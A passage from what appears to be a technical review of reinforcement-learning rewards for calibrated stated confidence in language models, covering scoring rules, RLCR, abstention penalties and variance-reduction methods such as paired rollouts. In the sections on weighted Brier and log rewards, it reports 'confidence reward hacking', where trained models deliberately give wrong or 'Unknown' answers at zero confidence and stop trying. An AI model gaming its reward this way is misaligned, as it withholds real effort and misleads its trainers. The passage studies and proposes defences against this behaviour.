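| EXAONE-3.5 / EXAONE-Deep | 0.130 / 0.104 | 0.302 / 0.288 | 51.1% / 45.2% |

The reasoning models were less accurate on NonambigQA, so answering more questions correctly can't explain their lower ECE. They were still clearly overconfident there.

Yoon and colleagues attribute the better calibration to how these models reason, which includes trying alternatives and revisiting earlier steps. Calibration improved steadily as the reasoning went on, and it worsened when they removed this exploratory behaviour from the text. Ordinary models also became better calibrated when the prompt included examples of this behaviour. This fits the earlier point that a correctness reward doesn't act directly on the confidence a model states at the end. Training can teach a model to check its work, and the checks give it better grounds for stating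 a confidence.

The cleanest test would be to switch reasoning on and off in the same model, which Qwen3-32B allows. Yoon and colleagues report that its expected calibration error on TriviaQA was 0.207 with reasoning off and 0.063 with it on. But the published results for Qwen3 with reasoning on are identical to those of another model, QwQ, on every measure. One set is probably a copying error, so this comparison is weaker evidence than it appears. R1-Distill-Qwen learned by imitating the output of a stronger reasoning model, so its good results are little evidence of how reinforcement learning affects confidence.

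Some newer commercial models still overstate their confidence by a wide margin. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano on social science labelling tasks. The ECE of their written confidence was 0.329 for GPT-5-mini and 0.270 for GPT-5-nano on a set of humorous edits to news headlines, and 0.624 and 0.446 on a task about the emotional tone of texts.

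A correction fitted to 1,000 labelled examples cut the ECE on the headlines to 0.031 and 0.008. But the corrected Brier scores were about 0.23, hardly better than the 0.25 a model would get by always writing 50%. The correction fixed the average confidence, but the corrected numbers did little to help find the wrong labels. These labels also rest on human judgement, so some apparent errors may be cases where people disagree.

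GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano are small models from an earlier generation, so their results may not carry over to today's strongest systems. The study also doesn't compare them with versions from before reinforcement learning. Developers would need to publish calibration plots like GPT-4's for each stage of training to show whether the latest models lose calibration, and at which step.

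## Choosing a reward for stated confidence

A reward based only on correctness is the same whatever confidence a model states after its answer. A trainer who wants the model to state its confidence honestly has to reward that too, usually with only one outcome per question. The reward formula determines whether the model maximizes its expected reward by stating the true probability that its answer is correct.

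### Squared error and absolute error

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the trainer penalises the absolute difference between the stated probability $c$ and the outcome, coded 1 or 0. The error is $1-c$ if the event happens and $c$ if it doesn't, so the expected error is

$$0.7(1-c)+0.3c=0.7-0.4c.$$

This keeps falling as $c$ rises, so the best report is 100%. Squared error behaves differently:

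| Stated probability | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Squared error is a proper score, so the best report is the true probability of 70%, even if the trainer sees only one outcome per question. Averaging several outcomes would make the updates less noisy without changing the best report. Absolute error pushes the forecast up equally strongly whatever its current value, as does a proper score after GRPO divides it by the group's spread.

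Absolute error does no harm when the target is itself a probability. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) sampled several answers to each question, measured how widely their meanings varied, and used held-out questions to convert that spread into a probability of error. They then rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for stating a number close to this probability. On factual questions, its ECE was 0.07, compared with 0.16 for a model trained on the Brier score of single outcomes. On school mathematics, which neither model had been trained on, the figures were 0.03 and 0.33.

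The comparison may be unfair to the Brier score. Jenane and colleagues fixed the answer before training the confidence, so all the rollouts in a group shared one outcome. They describe GRPO as using group-normalised rewards. If their version divided rewards by their spread within the group, it would have pushed the Brier-trained model towards extreme confidence values, while the other model had a target that didn't depend on luck.

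Grader errors also affect a proper score, which trains a model to state the probability that the grader will accept an answer. This may differ from the probability that the answer is right. If a grader rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones, an answer with a 90% chance of being right has an 83% chance of being accepted, so the model gets the highest expected score by stating 83% confidence.

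### Paying for the answer and the confidence together

A model can affect its score through both its answer and its stated confidence. If the trainer rewards only calibration, the model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* tested this by training a model on the Brier score alone, and the model's accuracy fell to zero.

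The method that the paper proposes, *reinforcement learning with calibration rewards* (RLCR), adds the Brier score to the correctness reward. With $a=1$ for a right answer and $a=0$ for a wrong one, the reward for stating confidence $c$ is

$$a-(c-a)^2.$$

For any given answer, the first term of the reward doesn't depend on $c$, so the Brier score makes the true probability $p$ the best confidence to report. Reporting $p$ gives an average reward of $p-p(1-p)=p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the answer most likely to be right also has the highest average reward. That average is 0.36 for an answer with a 60% chance of being right, 0.09 for one with a 30% chance, and 0 for a deliberate mistake reported with zero confidence.

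The model also earns more reward if it can tell whether its answers are right. If 60% of its answers are right, it earns an average of 0.36 per question when it can't tell which ones, and 0.60 when it always can. RLCR can therefore favour a less accurate method if its failures are easier to recognise. A method that is right 50% of the time, with no way to check, earns 0.25, while one that is right 45% of the time earns 0.45 if the model always recognises its failures. The theorem doesn't cover this because it compares answers whose chances of being right are already known, not methods of producing answers. A user who can act on the stated confidence may also prefer the less accurate method, but one who sees only the answers would not.

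*Beyond Binary Rewards* (ICLR 2026) tested RLCR on Qwen2.5-7B, using GRPO without spread normalisation. One training set had 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each requiring facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed none, one or both of those paragraphs, which made some questions much harder. The other set had 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its doubts and a confidence, in that order. The last two columns of the table average over question sets from outside the training domain. The classifier is a second model of the same size, trained to predict whether the first model's answers are right.

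| Training set and method | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy elsewhere | ECE elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: untrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA: correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: correctness reward and classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA: RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics: untrained | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
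| Mathematics: correctness reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics: correctness reward and classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.33 |
| Mathematics: RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration on the training tasks and lowered accuracy by less than one point. On other tasks it did better than the alternatives, but its ECE was still poor, at above 0.2. In the table, the correctness reward raised ECE only on unfamiliar tasks. On the training tasks ECE fell, as in the studies in the previous section, so the paper's claim that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration is too broad.

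Most of the benefit comes from the reward, not from asking the model to analyze its uncertainty. When the RLCR model skipped this analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. When the model trained for correctness was asked to include it, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

Another way to protect accuracy is to apply the calibration reward only to the stated confidence, not to the answer. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama-3-8B on trivia questions, using the log score to reward confidence stated from 0 to 10. ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63%. On medical exam questions, which the model hadn't trained on, ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.11. On common-sense questions, ECE hardly changed, from 0.28 to 0.29, though AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64.

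### When a wrong answer pays more

A developer who cares a lot about calibration might give the Brier term more weight. With weight $k$, a right answer earns $1-k(1-c)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-kc^2$. An honest model with success probability $p$ then earns

$$p-kp(1-p).$$

For $k=2$ and $p=0.3$, this is $0.3-0.42=-0.12$. A deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence gets a reward of 0, which is higher than the average for an honest attempt. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this *confidence reward hacking*. The table gives the average reward for an honest attempt, and a deliberate mistake gets more reward wherever that average is negative.

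| Chance of being right | Brier term, $k=1$ | Brier term, $k=2$ | Log score, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

To find out which rewards are safe, write $f(c)$ for the reward for a right answer and $g(c)$ for a wrong one. Tan and colleagues proved that a scheme never makes dishonesty or a deliberate mistake pay if and only if, for some function $w(c)\ge 0$,

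$$f'(c)=(1-c)\,w(c),\qquad g'(c)=-c\,w(c),\qquad f(0)\ge g(0).$$

The conditions on the slopes are the general form of a proper scoring rule. The last condition requires a right answer to earn at least as much as a wrong one at zero confidence. This is enough to ensure that the expected reward for honesty, $p\,f(p)+(1-p)\,g(p)$, never falls as $p$ rises. Its slope is $f(p)-g(p)$, which is at least zero at $p=0$ and never decreases, since $f$ rises with confidence and $g$ falls. If $w$ is positive everywhere, honesty and best effort earn strictly more than the alternatives.

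For the weighted Brier term, $f(0)=1-k$ and $g(0)=0$, so $k$ can't exceed 1. The log score fails at any weight, because the penalty for a right answer grows without limit as stated confidence approaches zero. A developer can fix this by restricting the range of confidence the model may state. If the range is 1/203 to 202/203 (roughly 0.5% to 99.5%), a log term with a weight of about 0.19 is safe.

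*Beyond Binary Rewards* demonstrated the problem with the log score in a toy task. The model saw up to five draws from a lottery with five possible results and had to predict the next one. Under a correctness reward plus the log score, it learned to give an invalid answer at zero confidence almost every time. With the Brier score instead, it predicted 34% of draws correctly, with an ECE of 0.02. On HotpotQA, the model trained with the log score showed no sign of reward hacking and was right 59.5% of the time.

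Tan and colleagues then found reward hacking on ordinary question sets. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The table shows accuracy with a correctness reward alone and with each of three calibration terms added to it.

| Question set | Correctness only | Brier, $k=1$ | Brier, $k=2$ | Log, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath, hard | 32.3% | 31.2% | 31.9% | 27.5% |
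| DeepMath, hard | 41.9% | 39.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| HotpotQA with paragraphs removed, easy | 62.7% | 63.2% | 53.0% | 20.2% |
| HotpotQA with paragraphs removed, hard | 21.0% | 20.3% | 9.6% | 2.0% |
| HotpotQA, unmodified | 65.7% | 65.0% | 65.1% | 64.7% |

On HotpotQA with paragraphs removed, the model trained with the $k=2$ reward gave about a sixth fewer correct answers to easy questions and less than half as many to hard ones. We would expect this if the model gives up where its chances are poor, and it did sometimes write "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The theory doesn't explain the result on hard BigMath problems, though. The model was right only 32% of the time there, so giving up should have increased its reward, yet accuracy barely changed. Perhaps it rarely gave up during training, so the algorithm had few such attempts to reinforce.

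Some developers would welcome "Unknown" on a question the model has a 30% chance of answering correctly. Even for them, it is a problem if the model stops trying early in training, because it then never learns to solve problems it could have learned to solve. On DeepMath, the model gave up on problems of every difficulty, although the same model learned to solve between 39% and 53% of them when trained with the correctness reward.

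### Penalties for wrong answers

A developer who wants a model to abstain can set the price openly. Kalai and colleagues propose a scheme that gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. An attempt with probability $p$ of success then earns

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p>t$. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. The expected reward is linear in $p$, so single outcomes are enough here too.

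With a single threshold $t$, the model learns only whether its confidence should be above or below $t$. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, one model earned half a point for abstaining, which sets the threshold at 50%. When the researchers later asked it for probabilities on HotpotQA, its ECE was 0.31, much closer to the correctness reward's 0.37 than to RLCR's 0.03.

A stated probability amounts to an answer at every threshold at once. A model that says 70% accepts all the bets with thresholds below 70% and declines the rest. Add up the payoffs of the accepted bets, giving the bet at threshold $t$ a weight of $2(1-t)$, and the totals are

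$$f(c)=\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,dt=1-(1-c)^2,\qquad g(c)=-\int_0^c 2t\,dt=-c^2.$$

This is the RLCR reward. Tan and colleagues proved that any non-negative weighting of the thresholds produces a scheme that gives no incentive for deliberate mistakes, as long as the integrals are finite. They also proved the converse, that every such scheme comes from a non-negative weighting, up to constants added to the two rewards. A developer can therefore choose a reward by deciding which thresholds matter most to users.

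### Rewards that lean one way

Rewards with the same best report can still penalize mistakes differently. RLCR penalizes overshooting the true probability as much as undershooting it by the same amount. Tan and colleagues built a range of safe rewards around RLCR. The range runs from the plain correctness reward, which doesn't penalize wrong confidence at all, to a reward they call the Brier-log hybrid, with $f(c)=c$ and $g(c)=c+\ln(1-c)$, which weights all the thresholds equally.

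The table gives the average reward a model loses by stating 50% or 90% when the true probability is 70%. The second row uses a reward from the overconfident side of the range, with the parameter set to 4.

| Reward | Loss from stating 50% | Loss from stating 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.024 | 0.018 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.047 | 0.130 |

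Any of the last three rewards would lead a model with exact estimates of its chances of being correct to report those estimates. When the estimates are uncertain, the rewards favour shifting the reported confidence towards whichever error is penalized less. In the experiments, models trained to lean towards underconfidence were generally less overconfident. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where many badly formatted answers distorted the accuracy figures.

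Qwen2.5-3B was more cautious under the Brier-log hybrid but also less accurate, solving 33% of the same easy DeepMath problems compared with 51% under RLCR. The hybrid doesn't reward deliberate mistakes, but it gives little reward for getting better at hard problems. As the chance of a correct answer, $p$, rises from 10% to 20%, the expected reward with honestly stated confidence rises by 0.10 under a correctness reward, by 0.03 under RLCR and by about 0.016 under the hybrid. This weak incentive may explain the lower accuracy.

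### Five rules for forecasting

In forecasting, the probability is the whole response, so the model has no separate answer to sabotage. Any proper scoring rule therefore has the right optimum, but the choice of rule may still matter in a training run of limited length. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained five versions of the open model GPT-OSS-120B, one per scoring rule, on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events. They used eight rollouts per question and no spread normalisation. The table gives results on 965 later questions, of which 28.5% resolved to "yes".

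| Training reward | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

The spherical rule divides the probability given to the actual outcome by $\sqrt{q^2+(1-q)^2}$, where $q$ is the forecast. The beta rules let the designer choose where on the probability scale errors are penalised most. Beta(2,8) emphasises low probabilities and Beta(8,8) emphasises those near 50%.

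All five versions had significantly better Brier scores than the untrained model. The log and Brier rewards were practically tied, each slightly ahead on some measures. Beta(8,8) left the model nearly as miscalibrated as before because it barely penalizes errors near the bottom of the scale. Its weight at a forecast of 10% is less than a thousandth of its weight at 50%. Many good forecasts are low because most of these events didn't happen.

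Turtel and colleagues ran training only once per rule, so the small differences could be due to chance. Average response length also varied widely, from 363 tokens under the spherical rule to 2,692 under Beta(8,8), so the same number of training steps didn't mean the same amount of computation. The log and Brier scores are both sound choices for a forecaster, while a rule that ignores part of the scale is a poor one.

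### Does calibration cost accuracy?

*Prospective Hindsight* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) says that papers on methods with an explicit calibration reward consistently report a loss of accuracy. It cites Leng and colleagues and the RLCR paper, but neither fits that description well. Leng and colleagues' calibrated reward model raised accuracy on school mathematics, and RLCR's accuracy losses on its training tasks were below one point.

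Later comparisons by other groups give a more mixed picture. Each cell shows the result of a correctness reward, then that of RLCR.

| Study and task | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Binary Rewards*, HotpotQA | 63.0% / 62.1% | 0.37 / 0.03 |
| *Beyond Binary Rewards*, mathematics | 72.9% / 72.7% | 0.26 / 0.10 |
| Fan and colleagues, mathematics | 70.6% / 68.2% | 0.20 / 0.16 |
| Fan and colleagues, code | 58.1% / 55.3% | 0.18 / 0.08 |

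Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, instead found higher accuracy on mathematics under RLCR than under the correctness reward. With Qwen3-8B, the model Fan and colleagues also used, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 65.3% and ECE fell from 0.32 to 0.14.

The proof for RLCR shows that giving the best answer doesn't conflict with stating honest confidence, but a real training run can still lose some accuracy. If a model has probability $p$ of being correct and states that confidence honestly, its expected reward is $p^2$. The slope of this reward is $2p$, compared with 1 for a correctness reward, so RLCR gives a weaker incentive to improve on problems the model solves less than half the time. The algorithm may also matter, because Fan and colleagues used the form of GRPO that divides by the spread of the group's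 rewards, and the original RLCR experiments left out that division.

Ma and colleagues address the conflict by scoring the answer and the confidence separately, so that each reward affects only its own part of the text. Their confidence target is partly the group's accuracy, a kind of label discussed in the next section. In Fan and colleagues' comparison, this method solved 72.2% of the mathematics problems, more than either reward in the table, but its ECE was 0.22. Wang and colleagues found it slightly less accurate than RLCR and slightly better calibrated. The evidence suggests that training for calibration may slightly reduce accuracy in some set-ups, but it doesn't show a general trade-off between the two.

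### Models that use only a few confidence values

A sound reward can still have little effect if the model rarely states the right confidence during training. Wang and colleagues sampled answers from three open models before any confidence training and found that fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated confidence below 50%, even though many of the answers were wrong. During RLCR training, ECE fell but AUROC didn't improve. The model had moved between a few values it used often without learning to separate right answers from wrong ones.

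The habit persists for the same reason as early lock-in. The expected update to a confidence value is its probability multiplied by its advantage, so a value the model rarely writes gets only a small update, even if it scores better. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right, and the model writes "95%" in 99 of 100 attempts and "60%" in the other. Under the Brier score, the expected update towards "60%" is 0.0012. If the model wrote each number half the time, the update would be 0.031, about 25 times as large.

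Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's own score, which is 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. They then balance the data so that every confidence value is equally common. The model learns its confidence from all the answers but its reasoning only from the correct ones. Starting RLCR from this model cut ECE from 0.14 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 on general reasoning, and raised accuracy by about two points on both. ECE and AUROC also improved for the four other confidence rewards they tested.

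In CREDO, Fan and colleagues calculate confidence from token probabilities instead of having the model write a number. The model ends its response with one of two reserved tokens, one for high confidence and one for low. The confidence is the probability of the "high" token divided by the combined probability of the two. This value varies smoothly with the model's parameters, so the trainer can reduce its squared error directly, as in supervised learning, without waiting for the model to sample a better value.

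In one training run, CREDO solved 75% of the mathematics problems with an ECE of 0.09, and 61% of the coding problems with an ECE of 0.05. In mathematics, its confidence took enough distinct values to give a user 372 possible cut-offs for accepting answers, compared with 15 for RLCR. Without the direct training on squared error, ECE in mathematics rose to 0.23. The drawback is that users can see the model's confidence only if the developer displays it, because it exists only in the token probabilities.

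Replacing written numbers after training helps less. Fan and colleagues averaged over the digits that a trained model might have written. This improved AUROC for every method, but ECE in mathematics remained well above CREDO's. The models had useful information about their chances of being right that their written numbers didn't fully reflect, but they had still learned the wrong scale for stating their confidence.

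### Giving extra weight to surprises

Prospective Hindsight, a method from Zhang and colleagues, has no calibration reward. After the model acts, but before anyone scores the result, the trainer asks it to predict success or failure, or to say it is unsure. If a definite prediction turns out wrong, that attempt gets more weight in the update (twice as much by default). The same parameters produce the action and the prediction, so the researchers expect both to improve together.

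They added this weighting to a self-distillation method and trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on science questions. By the end of training, the model failed in 24% of the attempts where it expected to succeed, compared with 34% without the weighting. Average accuracy was 64% with the weighting and 63% without it. Giving the same extra weight to randomly chosen attempts left that failure rate at 33%, so it matters which attempts get the weight. In a conversational task, a larger extra weight made the model predict failure almost every time, which reduced overconfident failures without making its predictions more useful.

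CREDO uses a similar idea, giving more weight to answers whose result is far from the stated confidence. Removing this weighting lowered accuracy by about three points in mathematics and four in code.

Both methods had their successes on tasks where a surprise usually reveals a gap in the model's knowledge. When outcomes depend on luck, a surprise may reveal nothing, and giving it extra weight changes what the model learns. Take the earlier choice between a sure reward of 0.5 and a gamble that pays 1 with probability 40% and otherwise nothing. A well-informed model predicts that the gamble will fail, so every win is a surprise. Against a baseline of 0.45, the gamble's true average advantage is $0.4\times0.55-0.6\times0.45=-0.05$. Doubling the weight of the wins turns it into

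$$0.4\times2\times0.55-0.6\times0.45=+0.17.$$

The sure reward's advantage stays at +0.05, so training now moves the model towards the worse option. If the gamble wins 60% of the time, losses are the more surprising outcome, so the same weighting moves the model away from the better option.

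## Taking luck out of the training signal: averaging, shared noise and better labels

When a trainer can't avoid noisy outcomes, the simplest way to remove some of the noise before the update is to average several independent outcomes of the same choice. For a fixed set of rollouts, averaging always makes the updates less variable. It changes what the model learns on average only if a later step is nonlinear, such as a pass mark or an exponential.

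### Repeating outcomes or sampling new rollouts

Suppose a trainer can afford $N$ outcomes. It can observe one outcome for each of $N$ rollouts, or $k$ outcomes for each of $N/k$ rollouts. Let $B$ be the part of the gradient's variance that comes from differences between rollouts, and $W$ the part that comes from luck when each rollout has one outcome. Averaging $k$ outcomes cuts the second part to $W/k$, but leaves fewer rollouts to average over. The variance of the batch's gradient is therefore

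$$\frac{k}{N}\left(B+\frac{W}{k}\right)=\frac{kB+W}{N}.$$

Luck contributes $W/N$ however the trainer splits the budget, but differences between rollouts contribute more as $k$ grows. If the number of outcomes is the only constraint, it is best to use one outcome for each fresh rollout. The table gives an example with 64 outcomes, $B=1$ and $W=4$.

| Outcomes per rollout | Rollouts | Variance of the gradient |
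|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.13 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.31 |

Repeats do no harm if $B$ is zero, as in the earlier choice between a sure reward of 0.5 and a gamble that pays 1 with probability 40%. When the model chooses each option half the time and the baseline is 0.45, each option contributes −0.025 on average, so all the variance comes from luck.

Drawing several outcomes per rollout is better than collecting more rollouts when rollouts are expensive and outcomes are cheap. If a rollout costs $c$ times as much as an outcome, the best number of outcomes per rollout is about $\sqrt{cW/B}$. With $c=9$ and the values above, the best number is six, which gives half the variance of single outcomes for the same money. So if an agent spends an hour writing a trading program, the trainer should run that program through a simulator many times. A laboratory experiment usually costs far more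 than the text that proposed it, so the trainer should run each proposal once and collect more proposals.

The same arithmetic applies to random grader errors. A single pass/fail verdict has a variance of at most 1/4. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) shows that the average of $K$ checklist verdicts on a response has a variance of at most $1/(4K)$ if their errors are independent. If the verdicts are equally noisy and each pair has a correlation of 0.3, averaging eight of them cuts the variance by 61%, compared with 87.5% if their errors were independent, and adding more verdicts can never cut it by more than 70%. Reward-model ensembles built on one shared network have the same limitation.

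### Averaging before dividing by the spread

GRPO's spread normalisation is nonlinear, so averaging outcomes before normalising changes what the model learns. The derivation below extends the earlier one for single outcomes and is not from Bereket and Leskovec's paper.

Suppose the trainer can repeat an event $k$ times, and it happens in a share $\bar y$ of the repeats. Each rollout states a probability, and its reward is its average proper score over the repeats. If the forecasts in a group lie close to $c$, with mean $\bar q$ and standard deviation $s$, rollout $i$ has an advantage of about

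$$w(c)\,(\bar y-c)\,(q_i-\bar q)$$

before the division, where $w(c)$ is positive and depends on the scoring rule. The standard deviation of the group's rewards is $w(c)\,|\bar y-c|\,s$. Dividing by it removes the size of the gap between $\bar y$ and $c$ and keeps only its sign, so the expected advantage becomes

$$\big[P(\bar y>c)-P(\bar y<c)\big]\,\frac{q_i-\bar q}{s}.$$

Training pushes the forecast up if the observed share $\bar y$ is more likely to fall above it than below it. The forecast therefore settles at the *median* of $\bar y$, whereas an ordinary policy gradient would settle at the mean, which is the true probability. Absolute error has the same optimum as this training. With one outcome, the median is 100% for any event more likely than not, which is the overconfidence that Bereket and Leskovec found.

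| Outcomes averaged | Learned forecast, 70% event | Learned forecast, 95% event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 67% | 100% |
| 5 | 80% | 100% |
| 10 | 70% | 100% |
| 20 | 70% | 95% |

Averaging more outcomes doesn't move the forecast smoothly toward the truth, because the average of a few outcomes can take only a few values. With two outcomes, the target for a 70% event is 50%, although a forecast above 50% might stay there for a long time because the downward push is so weak. The median of the average of $k$ outcomes is always within about $0.7/k$ of the true probability, so ten outcomes limit the error to about 7 percentage points.

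That error is still serious for nearly certain events. For a 99% event, the median falls below 100% only with at least 69 outcomes. A forecaster trained this way could become well calibrated for mid-range probabilities and still treat every rare disaster as impossible.

The order of averaging and normalising also matters. If the trainer normalises the advantage for each outcome and then averages, the push stays at $2p-1$ for an event with probability $p$, however many outcomes it averages. Removing the division from the normalisation is simpler than either order and works with one outcome.

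### Giving every rollout the same luck

Averaging requires extra outcomes. A trainer who controls the source of the luck can instead give every rollout in a group the same luck, so it partly cancels when the algorithm compares them. Statisticians have long used this technique, called *common random numbers*, in simulations.

Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, applied shared noise to a language model that uses tools in a simulated back office. The model handles requests such as cancelling an order, and its tools sometimes fail. In ordinary training, a tool may fail in one rollout and work in another. With *paired rollouts*, all the rollouts for a prompt share a hidden schedule that fixes which calls will fail. The schedule is defined by events, such as the second attempt to read a given customer's record, so two rollouts can share it even if they act in a different order. Each new group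 of rollouts gets a new schedule, so the odds of a failure in any single rollout are the same as in ordinary training.

The benefit depends on what Sakib calls the *luck share*, the fraction of the reward's variance that the schedule explains:

$$\lambda=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{env}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{env}}+\sigma^2_{\text{pol}}}.$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{env}}$ is the variance between schedules and $\sigma^2_{\text{pol}}$ is the variance that remains when the schedule is fixed. Pairing multiplies the variance of the difference between two rollouts' rewards by $1-\lambda$. In the back office, the luck share $\lambda$ was about 0.35 before training and about 0.5 after. At 0.5, a trainer without pairing would need twice as many comparisons for the same precision.

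A more precise comparison of rewards doesn't guarantee a more precise gradient. Sakib worked out the exact condition for a grader that sometimes fails correct responses but never passes wrong ones. In a group of $G$ rollouts, let $S_i$ be the gradient of rollout $i$'s log-probability, $\bar S$ the group's average of these gradients, and $C$ the set of rollouts that truly succeeded. Let $g$ be the group's update with a perfect grader, averaged over its rollouts. Without spread normalisation, pairing lowers the gradient's variance if and only if

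$$G^2\,\mathbb{E}\,\|g\|^2<\mathbb{E}\sum_{i\in C}\|S_i-\bar S\|^2.$$

The left side measures how much is lost when a shared grading error eliminates the whole group's update. The right side measures how much independent errors, which affect individual successes, distort the comparison between rollouts.

Pairing can raise the gradient's variance when all the successes push the model in the same direction. In Sakib's example, a model with a single parameter chooses between a right and a wrong action, with eight rollouts and a 10% error rate. Pairing lowers the variance of the reward differences by 9% but raises the variance of the gradient 2.2-fold. Successful rollouts of a language model differ more from one another. In Sakib's measurements at eight checkpoints, the left side was between 19% and 27% of the right, and pairing lowered the gradient's variance by 21–30% under grader errors and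 by 40–63% under tool faults.

Pairing also prevents the model from learning from false differences between correct rollouts. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group are correct, and the grader independently fails each with probability 10%. The grader will fail some rollouts and pass others in 57% of such groups. With one failure, spread normalisation gives that rollout an advantage of −2.47 and each of the others +0.35. In training, 55.8% of all-correct groups had these false differences without pairing, and none did with it. The absence of false differences may also explain why whole-group errors did less damage than separate ones in the coding experiment described earlier.

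The effect on learning is less certain. For each kind of noise, Sakib trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model three times with pairing and three times without. When a quarter of eligible tool calls were faulty, the paired models completed 66.8% of the final test tasks and the unpaired models 61.8%, an average gain of 5.1 percentage points before rounding. The gain ranged from 1 to 10 points across the three pairs of runs.

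But pairing missed Sakib's main preregistered criterion, which was based on average performance over the whole of training. It required an average gain of at least 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a gain in every pair of runs. Under tool faults, the average gain was 0.037, but one pair showed a loss of 0.002. Under grader errors, the average gain was 0.003, and not every pair showed a gain. There was little left to gain there, since models trained with independent grader errors finished at 88.0% and models trained without noise at 89.9%.

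A drawback of pairing is that an unlucky schedule can make every rollout in a group fail, and an easy one can let every rollout pass. Under tool faults, more than half of the paired groups had identical rewards and so provided no training signal, compared with about 13% of the unpaired groups.

With spread normalisation, shared noise can also make training favour the worse option, a danger the condition above doesn't capture. Suppose half of a group of eight takes a sure reward of 0.5, and the other half takes a gamble with a 40% chance of paying 2 and otherwise nothing. The gamble is better, since it is worth 0.8 on average. If the four gambles are independent, their average advantage after the division is +0.11, so training favours gambling. If they share one draw, they all get +1 in 40% of groups and −1 in the rest, for an average of −0.2, which favours the sure reward.

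Without the division, pairing rollouts leaves the expected update unchanged, which gives trainers who use pairing another reason to drop the division. Sakib's experiments kept it, but this problem affects pass/fail rewards less because they have no large wins or losses for the division to shrink.

Trading groups are partly paired already, since every rollout on a prompt has the same ten days of prices. Subtracting the group's mean removes a rise or fall that affects all the portfolios equally, but not the luck of the single stock that one rollout happened to pick.

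### Replaying the model's own luck

A language model adds randomness by sampling its words, even if the environment has none. In a long task, this makes it hard to tell which decision deserves credit. A search agent may write a good first query, then sample a poor second one and give a wrong answer. GRPO lowers the probability of both queries because it gives the same advantage to everything in the episode.

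A trainer can test a decision by returning to it, trying an alternative and letting the model finish the episode again. On average, the difference between the two final scores equals the effect of changing the decision, but any single difference also includes the luck of every word sampled afterwards. In *Same Luck, Different Choice*, Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026) remove much of this luck with TWICE, a method that replays the same random numbers after the alternative decision.

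This is possible because sampling a word is equivalent to adding a random number from a certain distribution to each candidate word's score and taking the highest total. TWICE labels each set of random numbers by its turn, line and position, so the two versions of the episode use the same random numbers in each later turn, even if the alternative query is longer. If the decision hardly changes what follows, the model often writes the same ending, and the two versions get the same score.

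Suppose one query leads to a correct answer 55% of the time and another 45%. With independent endings, the scores differ in about half of all pairs, and the worse query scores higher in 20% of pairs. If sharing luck worked perfectly, the scores would differ in only 10% of pairs, and the better query would score higher in all of them. The variance of the difference would fall from 0.495 to 0.09. In general, sharing luck multiplies this variance by $1-\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two scores. Surio and colleagues measured an average $\rho$ of 0.57, so their method removed a little over half of the variance.

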